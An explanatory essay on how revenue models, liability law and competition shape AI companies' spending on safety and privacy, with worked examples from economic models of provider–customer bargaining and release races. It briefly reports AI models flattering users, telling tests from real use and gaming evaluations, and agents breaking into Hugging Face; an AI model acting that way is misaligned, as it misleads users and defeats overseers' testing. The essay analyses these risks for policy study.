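# How business incentives shape which safety and privacy measures AI companies adopt

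## What AI companies sell, which safety measures they can choose, and which laws they face

AI companies decide how much to spend on preventing harm from each model they sell. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, test it before release, monitor it for abuse afterwards, or limit who sees personal data. A safety measure is any technique, test, restriction or procedure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, including harm to privacy. The law requires some of these measures but leaves many to the companies, whose choices depend heavily on what a measure costs, how much it earns, which lawsuits it prevents and how it affects future laws.

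Observers give several explanations for these choices. Some argue that customers and courts reward safe products, others that companies that take time over safety lose out to competitors. More suspicious observers argue that companies choose protective techniques partly to reduce their legal risk, or that the largest companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. These explanations can all be true at once, even of a single measure. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a novel protects the novelist's copyright and makes the company less likely to be sued.

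### From the data centre to the user

A typical AI product involves four parties. A cloud provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, owns data centres and rents out computing power. A model developer uses that power to train a model (to adjust its billions of numerical parameters until it answers well) and then to run it. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. A business customer builds the model into its own product, such as a bank's help desk or a tool for programmers. The fourth party is the person who uses that product. AI can also harm people outside this chain, such as the target of an AI-written scam or a patient whose records ended up in the training data.

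The same company often holds several of these positions. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and resell its models through their cloud marketplaces. They also compete with it. Those marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). Reuters calculated that the two cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of sales they made for Anthropic in 2025, as reported in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙). Cloud marketplaces typically offer rival models side by side, so a customer who dislikes one developer's restrictions can try another developer's model without changing cloud provider.

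Developers earn money in a few ways, and each gives them a slightly different reason to care about safety.

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, which customers pay for by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word. Businesses paying this way accounted for about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in first-half revenue (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic therefore loses a little revenue each time a filter blocks one of their requests by mistake.

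Subscriptions matter more to OpenAI, which draws half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it has 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*), so roughly one user in twelve pays.

Google and Meta rely on advertising. Google's search business alone made $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company that sells advertising has more to lose than other companies from a technique that hides users' data from it.

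Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can earn money by hosting these models or selling related services, but they cannot monitor or withdraw the copies that other people run.

### How much money is at stake, and who receives it

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both had grown by nearly half in three months. The two totals are not directly comparable because, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic books the full price of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI books only its own share in some of those channels. OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion.

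Infrastructure spending is even larger. An estimate in Chang (2026), *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' guidance and gets $720–740 billion, with over $210 billion of it spent in the third quarter.

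Frontier developers have promised to pay for much of this capacity years ahead. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing services and equipment, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn points out that many of its customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, which gives a company in that position a strong reason to avoid anything that slows a launch.

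Business spending on frontier models is concentrated in a few companies. Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to model APIs (the interfaces through which customers' software calls models), OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to *2026* (2026), an annual study of business spending on AI by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. These shares are estimates because the study draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, as reported in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

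Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Menlo's three shares give 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067. But Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the index for frontier models at about 1,150, below the agencies' threshold. Akimitsu finds severe concentration only further up the supply chain, in steps such as advanced chip packaging (8,100).

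The two results differ mainly because Akimitsu measures usage, on one platform that routes requests to many models, while Menlo's shares measure spending. Open models handle 19% of American businesses' tokens but receive only 4% of the spending, roughly in line with their lower prices, which average 13 cents per million tokens against 70 cents for closed models. Many companies can supply an adequate model, but very few can charge frontier prices. More rivals might therefore skip a costly safeguard than the spending shares suggest.

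Buyers are concentrated too. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses payment records from the corporate-card company Ramp, reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of these heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their requests will count far more than the median customer's. Customers also seem able to switch providers easily. Among Ramp's clients, 44.8% pay Anthropic, 40.6% pay OpenAI and 56.8% pay for any AI at all, so at least 28.6% pay both companies.

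### The measures on offer

The table lists nine common measures. The last four are privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a company use data while limiting who can see or infer personal information.

| Measure | What it does | What it costs | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Adjusts the model so that it declines dangerous requests | Staff and computing time; some refusals of harmless requests | Users and possible victims of misuse |
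| Output filters | Check answers and block some of them | Computing on every request; false alarms | People the blocked content would hurt; the company, if they might sue |
| Capability tests | Probe for dangerous skills before release | Expert time; days or weeks of delay | The public, if the company acts on the results |
| Restricted release | Limits a model to vetted customers, or withholds some functions | Lost sales | Possible victims of misuse; customers with early access |
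| Usage monitoring | Scans activity for signs of abuse | Storage and reviewers; users' privacy | Possible victims of misuse; the company, which learns how people use its product |
| Encryption | Scrambles data so that only key-holders can read it | Little for stored data; a great deal for computing on scrambled data | Users and business customers; the company after a breach |
| Federated learning | Trains on data where it already sits and collects only model updates | Engineering work; sometimes accuracy | People whose records stay in place; organisations that cannot pool data |
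| Differential privacy | Adds measured random noise to hide any one person's contribution | Accuracy, especially for small groups | People in the data |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real records or texts with artificial ones | Generation and checking; lost detail | People in the original data, if no copies slip through; the company, which needs fewer permissions |

Companies usually combine these. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The report also warns that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous skill.

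Safety and privacy measures can also conflict. Storing what customers type makes it easier to monitor for abuse, but some businesses do not want anyone to store their records. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to "data retention issues" with its Fable model, along with some unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. He does not estimate how much each contributed, so this is only weak evidence that a safeguard can reduce revenue.

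### The laws that bear on them

Data protection law governs the use of information about identifiable people. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous data, so companies have a legal as well as an ethical reason to consider privacy techniques.

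Copyright law applies both when a developer copies works to train a model and when the model's output reproduces one of them. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. The total could be very large for a developer found to have wilfully infringed a library of training texts.

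People injured by defective products or careless conduct can claim compensation under product liability and negligence law. American lawyers still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

AI-specific rules are the newest group. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bengio and colleagues list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that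 links a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

### A simple condition for adoption

One inequality can hold all these considerations together. It is an aid to thought, and real companies decide in a messier way. A company adopts a measure when

**extra revenue + avoided fines and damages + value of lighter future regulation > direct cost + cost of delay or lost capability**

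Each term is an expected value, so a 5% chance of paying $100 million in damages counts as $5 million. Extra revenue comes from customers who would not buy, or would pay less, without the measure. The value of lighter future regulation, which the company gains if its visible precautions persuade legislators to hold back, is the hardest term to observe. Among the losses, delay may drive customers to a rival, and lost capability includes useful answers that a cautious model no longer gives.

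Harm to outsiders appears in a company's accounts only to the extent that a court, regulator or customer makes it affect the company's income or costs. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to society's defences against AI risks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or backing up critical systems. They write that developers "only internalise some of the potential cost" of those risks, and because the benefits of stronger defences spread so widely, no single party has enough reason to pay for them.

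An invented example shows how much the absence can matter. A company is considering two measures, neither of which delays a launch or affects future regulation. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | 4 | 4 |
| Avoided liability | 14 | 1 |
| Cost | 15 | 15 |
| **Gain or loss to the company** | **+3** | **−10** |
| Outside harm prevented | 3 | 100 |

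The company adopts A and rejects B, but B is better for society as a whole. Avoided liability is mostly money the company would have paid someone else, so it cancels out when everyone's gains and losses are added up. Without it, A costs 15 and prevents 3 of harm, which isn't worth it even if the 4 in revenue reflects a real benefit to customers. B also costs 15 but prevents 100 of harm.

Liability can exceed harm, as it does for A, because American copyright law allows damages without proof of loss and European fines can rise with a company's turnover. Harm exceeds liability, as it does for B, when victims cannot trace an injury to a particular model, or when each victim's share of the harm is too small to be worth suing over.

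Fairly modest changes would lead the company to adopt B. It would do so if avoided liability rose above 11, which means the law would have to make the company expect to bear a little over a tenth of the harm. It would also adopt B if customers paid more than 14 for it.

Delay, by contrast, makes a measure less worthwhile, and at current revenues it can outweigh everything else. Anthropic's third-quarter sales work out at about $1.3 billion a week. A postponed launch that lost the company 1% of one week's sales would add $13 million to the cost of a measure, enough to make A unprofitable as well.

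The condition also assumes that a company considers only its own finances, but at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation and must consider more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. Directors under such a duty could choose B and accept the loss of 10. It is unclear how often they would do so, though Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks that Anthropic plays down in it how much it is willing to pay for safety.

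## The view that customers and liability make safety pay

The most hopeful view is that AI companies adopt safety measures because doing so makes money. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot promises a refund that the agency does not offer. The agency loses the traveller's goodwill, perhaps pays damages, and will want a model that makes fewer false promises. If enough customers want such a model, the extra revenue and avoided damages cover the cost of a safety measure, and the developer adopts it without pressure from legislators.

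Customers can apply this pressure quickly. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised fixes, some to arrive the same day. Because customers can compare products, rivals whose models flatter people then have a reason to fix them too. But quick fixes can be incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tested ChatGPT for flattery in early May and still got results he called "extremely weird".

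*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, the company's president, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Anthropic publishes its models' limits and the tricks that get around their restrictions, much as a carmaker might publish crash tests. The hope is that buyers will come to expect the same of every supplier, which would create an informal minimum standard. Fortune headed part of its profile of the company "Safety leads to sales". Anthropic's lead in sales to businesses fits that claim, though many of those customers may just like how well its models write code.

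This explanation hardly depends on companies' motives. Michael Froman, interviewing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the Council on Foreign Relations, told him that a cynic would say "this is all marketing". Even if the cynic is right, a company that only wants to look safe has to supply some real safety if buyers can check what they are getting.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei grew concerned while at OpenAI that market incentives, combined with the ease of improving models by adding data and computing power, could undermine safety. Anthropic responded by trying to make competition encourage safety instead.

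In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) describes a race to the top as one in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". The company published its first safety framework in September 2023 and hoped that others would introduce similar ones, which might over time become voluntary industry standards or shape the law. The argument therefore relies on political pressure as well as commercial pressure from customers.

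Anthropic counts this part of its plan as a success, although it is less satisfied with other parts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies added filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. The timing suggests that Anthropic influenced them, but *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's business and mission, points out that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused them. Companies that expect to face the same regulators may well write similar documents.

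### A model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out mathematically how much each company in a supply chain will spend on safety, which examples like these can't show. It considers one model provider and several competing businesses that use its model. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

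The companies act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete. Each chooses how much to sell, and prices adjust until everything sells.

At every step the companies maximise their own profit and foresee what will follow. Only the agencies are harmed by accidents, through lost reputation or penalties. The provider cares about safety because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes them less trouble.

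An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

**c = a + b / n^β**

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training cannot prevent. The second term is the safety penalty, the extra cost of imperfect training. It shrinks as the effective amount of safety data, n, grows. The number b sets the size of the penalty, and β sets how quickly data reduces it. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, which describe how models' errors fall as training data increases.

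With b = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of n:

| Effective safety data, n | Safety penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 |

Each halving takes four times as much data, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. (Setting b to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Tsoy's results assume a much smaller penalty, one that could never drive an agency out of business.)

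The effective amount combines data from two sources. If the provider trains on p data points and an agency adds k of its own, then

**n = k + (p + 1)^ρ**

where ρ lies between 0 and 1. The provider's general data counts for less than an agency's because it fits the agency's work less well. The extra 1 stands for whatever safety the model had to begin with.

At ρ = 0.5, the provider needs about 10,000 points to match 100 of an agency's own points, and about 160,000 to match 400. But the provider's training helps every agency at once. Raising n from 100 to 400 takes 150,000 more points from the provider, or 300 more from each agency. If all points cost the same, the provider is therefore the cheaper source when it has more than 500 customers. At ρ = 0.8, the provider needs only about 1,470 more points, so it is cheaper with just five customers. General safety training is therefore good value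 when it transfers well to particular jobs.

#### Why the agencies buy so much

An agency keeps adding data until the next point would cost more than it saves. Every point costs the same and saves a little less than the one before, so the agency has a target for n and adds whatever the provider's training doesn't cover. If the target is 400 points, the agency adds 300 when the provider's training is worth 100 and 150 when it is worth 250.

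The target rises more slowly than the cost of accidents. With β = 0.5, the cost of each accident has to rise eightfold before an agency quadruples its target from 100 to 400, which only halves the accident rate. Heavier fines or damages therefore improve safety, but a court or regulator that relies on them alone may need to make them very large.

Competition makes the agencies aim for more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can undercut its rivals and take some of their customers. It gains these sales largely at its rivals' expense, so they add little to the industry's total profit. When all the agencies spend money on safety to win customers from each other, much of the effect on sales cancels out, but their chatbots become safer. By Tsoy's formulas, five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated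 and interchangeable aim for about 76% more safety data than a cartel would choose.

That is "too much" only from the point of view of the agencies' and provider's owners. Tsoy also compares the result with a broader measure that adds consumers' gains from buying but omits the direct harm accidents do to them. The same five agencies fall slightly short of that standard, but they would exceed it if their services were closer substitutes.

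Adding competitors does not always increase safety, either. Each additional agency leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. Going from two agencies to five, with the same services, lowers each agency's target by about 22%.

#### Why the provider may buy too little

The provider receives only part of what its training is worth to the agencies. It has already spent the money by the time the provider and agencies bargain, and the agencies have no reason to reimburse it. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates alone, and no one pools what they would pay.

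The shortfall can be large. If the provider captures half of the value it creates, ρ is 0.5 and the agencies are still adding their own data, the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. In this case the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference through their own, more expensive programmes. The chatbots are less safe when the profit-maximising amount of training by the provider exceeds the agencies' target, because no agency would go that far alone.

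The provider also invests more in safety when it charges a subscription instead of a fee per token. A per-token fee raises the cost of each sale and weakens an agency against its rivals, so a dollar paid to the provider costs the agency more than a dollar. A subscription avoids this and leaves more for the two sides to share. With the five agencies above and ρ = 0.5, a provider that charges per token does about 27% less safety training than one that charges a subscription. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from per-token fees.

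In Tsoy's model, the effect of making the provider liable for accidents depends on whether the liability is new. If a legislator moves part of the existing burden from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match. No one's profit changes, and neither does total investment. Additional liability increases investment when training can prevent most of the accidents, but when it can't, the extra cost shrinks the business and investment may fall.

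Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, as long as customers find it hard to switch. If switching were effortless, providers would cut fees until they earned nothing from their clients. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the assumption that switching is hard looks doubtful. In this framework, agencies that choose an open-weight model are generally less safe because they don't get the provider's additional training.

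### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, though a very strict one might lead agencies to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a less reassuring result with a simpler model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A "generalist" company builds an AI model with some level of safety, then one "specialist" adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and the two companies agree how to split that revenue before either invests. Each company's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes.

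The table shows what happens in three situations if they split the revenue equally. All quantities are in the model's own units.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the generalist finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

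Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the generalist did nothing, the product would end up at 0.25 and the generalist's share of the revenue would fall, so it contributes. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop contributing and still collect half the revenue from a product at that level. The specialist is left with almost nothing, but that is still better for it than abandoning the product.

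A rule of 0.49 lowers safety only slightly. But with an equal split, any rule between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies some of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires.

Rules that bind both companies can do much better, as the last column shows. Each company would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so when the other's turn comes. A law makes that promise credible, so a profit-seeking company might even ask for one.

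Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's squared costs, lack of competition, and lack of explicit bargaining over fees. Judging from the equations, two of these seem to matter most.

The two models differ first in the shape of costs and benefits. Tsoy's agencies have a target and fill any gap below it, with or without a law, so a standard below the target changes nothing. Laufer's specialist adds a fixed improvement and fills a larger gap only when the law compels it, and the generalist exploits that compulsion. The models also differ in timing. Laufer's generalist has a guaranteed share of the revenue and pays none of the specialist's costs. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after training, so leaving the agencies more work reduces the fee they can afford. Competition seems less important here because the agencies would have a target without it, though it changes how high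 that target is.

Frontier developers mostly sell access to models they have already trained, and many customers can leave at short notice. This is closer to the order of events in Tsoy's paper than to a revenue share fixed in advance. Small customers, however, pay the listed price without bargaining. Both papers are theoretical, and neither estimates its numbers from real companies, so they are more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for judging how often it does.

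### How far the incentive reaches

Tsoy's model covers errors that are fairly frequent and individually small, and it explicitly excludes catastrophes. Frontier developers do not regard catastrophes as far-fetched. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz complains that the S-1 filing mentions such risks only briefly and treats the problem of making models behave as intended mostly as a routine matter.

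The cost equation would be hard to extend to catastrophes. Travel agencies can count bad answers and see whether training reduces them, but no one can learn from a series of catastrophes. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $100 million. Even if courts worked perfectly, the company's calculation would leave out nine-tenths of the expected harm.

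Customers' complaints also steer companies towards fixing the faults that customers notice. On a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Adler distinguished "brand safety", which keeps a model from saying things that offend people, from the problem of AI agents that pursue goals their users never wanted, which he thinks matters more. A company can do very well at brand safety without making much progress on that problem.

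Adler's main objection, which applies even to risks that customers notice, is that competition does not ensure that every developer becomes safe enough. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (2025), he accepts that competition pushes companies to improve, and notes that Anthropic has not, to his knowledge, claimed that this is enough. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. People targeted by a scam or a cyberattack have no say in which model the attacker used, so they cannot avoid a careless developer the way its customers can.

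A hypothetical example shows both the value of the race and its limit. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% risk of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1.9%. But the tenth now accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and the other nine can do little about that share by becoming even safer. Adler therefore wants to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for all. Anthropic's own plan also involved governments eventually, so the two disagree less about the end goal than about how far to trust competition in the meantime.

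If companies already fund the safety work that is profitable for them, charities, governments and universities that fund more of it may only save them money. Say a developer would spend $50 million on stopping users from tricking its model, because business customers insist on it. If a charity funds $10 million of equivalent work, the developer spends $40 million, and the model is exactly as safe as it would have been. Tsoy's agencies respond the same way when the provider does more training. On this argument, donors should favour work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as long-shot research on controlling much more capable systems, methods for verifying treaties, or campaigns for stricter laws.

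Some people go further and argue that visible failures make customers and governments demand more safety, so preventing small failures might delay the response to larger dangers. For instance, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, developers had a much stronger commercial reason to pay for containment. Relying on small failures to improve safety is risky, because they hurt people too and nobody can be sure that the next one will stay small.

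The basic argument is strongest when outside work replaces a company's own dollar for dollar. Much research instead makes safety cheaper for everyone, including developers that would otherwise have bought very little. In Tsoy's model, this lower cost leads each agency to aim for more safety data. With β = 0.5, a discovery that halves the cost of the data raises that target by about 59% and reduces accidents by about a fifth.

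## The view that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety

Safety work uses computing power and engineers' time that a company could use to finish a better model sooner. Critics of the race between AI companies argue that competition therefore makes AI more dangerous. A company keeps the gains from finishing first, while other people bear much of the harm from an accident.

Suppose a company could release a model a month earlier by skipping some tests. This would raise its chance of winning a $100 billion market by two percentage points, which is worth $2 billion. It would also add a 0.1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 billion. If the company would bear only a tenth of that damage, its own expected cost is $1 billion, so it skips the tests. Its rivals have the same incentive. Once they all skip the tests, no company's chance of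 winning has improved much, but the extra risk remains.

Some people in the industry think this is already happening. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) also quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger, who agreed that AI could kill everyone but believed that Anthropic was trying its best. The two opinions are compatible, because a company that wants to be careful may still race if it expects its rivals to.

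Much of the formal work on this problem goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster because the other teams stop once it succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model and keeps its idea of "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. The worse a team considers losing to a rival, the less reason it has to be careful, and it has very little if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

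### Why two companies might both release too early

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies, each deciding when to release a new product that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, each company either releases its product or holds it back for testing. By the end of that period everyone knows whether a released product is safe, and its maker withdraws it if it isn't. A company that waited then decides whether to release, based on its own test and anything it has learned from its rival.

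The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they fail to detect some unsafe ones. The two companies' risks are correlated because they build their products in similar ways and may make the same mistakes. A company that causes an accident pays for only part of the damage. A company that releases a safe product first has a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in customers, data or capability from releasing before its rivals. In this model, it keeps more than half of the market after the other company enters.

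Here is an example that satisfies the paper's conditions, with all amounts in millions of dollars:

- There is a 50% chance that the products are unsafe, and either both are safe or neither is.
- A company alone in the market earns 1,000 per period from a safe product and pays 1,200 in liability for an unsafe one. Two companies that share the market equally each earn or pay half as much.
- Tests catch 95% of unsafe products.
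- A company that releases a safe product first keeps 80% of the market in the second period.

The table shows what each company can expect to earn over the two periods, with A's profit first.

| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases now** | 200, 200 | 300, 100 |
| **A waits** | 100, 300 | 221, 221 |

If both release now, each has an even chance of gaining 500 or losing 600 in the first period, an average loss of 50. In the second period each earns 500 if the products are safe, or 250 on average, which brings the expected total to 200. If both wait, each expects 250 minus about 29 for unsafe products that get past the tests, or about 221.

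Company A earns more by releasing now whatever company B does. It earns 200 instead of 100 if B also releases now, and 300 instead of 221 if B waits. B faces the same choice, so both release now and earn 200 each, although they would have earned 221 each by waiting. The difference is much larger for the public, because an unsafe product reaches the market 50% of the time if both companies release now, but only about 5% of the time if both wait.

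Whether the companies race depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the first company kept less than 60% of the market instead of 80%, both would wait. Similar technology tends to make a race more likely, because a lead over a rival is only useful if the rival also has a safe product to sell. In this example, both products would be safe a quarter of the time if their risks were independent, and half the time if the risks were perfectly correlated.

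Waiting is also worthwhile only if the tests are good. If they caught less than about 91% of unsafe products, the companies would earn more if both released now than if both waited, so even a cartel would release early. Bengio and colleagues report that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, which suggests that tests good enough to make waiting more profitable may be hard to build.

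### Fear of missing out, and waiting for someone else to go first

Small changes to the numbers lead to quite different behaviour. The table shows two more cases. In the first case, the liability for an unsafe product rises from 1,200 to 1,400 and nothing else changes. In the second case, liability is also 1,400, but the first company keeps only 60% of the market and tests catch only 80% of unsafe products.

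| | Fear of missing out | Waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 150 each | 150 each |
| Only one releases now | 200 for it, 100 for its rival | 100 for it, 200 for its rival |
| Both wait | 216 each | 124 each |

In the first case, a company that expects its rival to wait will wait too, because 216 is more than 200. But if it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because 150 is more than 100. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and the companies may race only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

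A believable promise to wait would be enough to stop this race. It would not be enough in the original example, because a company would still do better by releasing even if it knew its rival was going to wait. An outsider who sees two companies race can't easily tell which situation they are in.

The second case produces the opposite problem. If one company releases, the other can learn for free from the result whether its own product is safe, and still take 40% of the market. Each would like the other to go first, so neither releases, and they earn 124 each when they could have earned 150. This is too slow for their owners, but it reduces the chance that an unsafe product reaches the market from 50% to 18%, so the public is better off if accidents do enough damage to other people.

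The fear-of-missing-out result assumes that when both companies release an unsafe product, each pays only half of the liability because it has only half of the customers. That is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from bad medical advice, but less reasonable for a single disaster. Suppose each company in the original example had to pay the full 1,400 however many customers it had. Both would then lose money by releasing together, so a company that expected its rival to release would wait.

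### How much liability a company should face

For a single company with no rivals, Choi and colleagues find the amount of liability at which the most profitable release date is also the best one for society:

**L = D / (1 + C)**

Here L is what the company pays if its product is unsafe, D is the total damage, and C is the benefit consumers get from a safe product. All three are multiples of the company's profit from a safe product. The condition means that the company's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefit.

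Suppose a safe product is worth 1,000 to the company and 3,000 to its customers. The company receives a quarter of the benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the damage. If an accident does 4,800 of damage, the right liability is 1,200. The company's potential gains and losses are then each a quarter of society's, so the company and society rank the choices in the same order. A liability of 4,800 would make the company too cautious, and it would shelve some products whose benefits to customers justify the risk.

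But 1,200 is the liability in the original example, where both companies release early. Counting consumers' benefits and all the damage, society's expected gain is 1,600 if both release early and 1,766 if both wait. The condition gives the two companies the right incentives as a pair but doesn't stop them from competing against each other.

More liability would help here. With these numbers, liability above 1,600 would lead each company to wait regardless of what its rival did. That threshold is a third higher than the liability a monopolist should face. A court would have to know a lot about the market to choose such a figure, and the same penalty could hold back worthwhile products elsewhere.

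Choi and colleagues instead suggest reducing the first-mover advantage, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader's product. They also want academics to have more access to computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation of release decisions may be necessary.

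### Racing to build general AI

Some companies are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this competition as a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of being first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe.

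When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains.

Staying in the race can be rational because a company may gain little by leaving. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe affects companies whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win.

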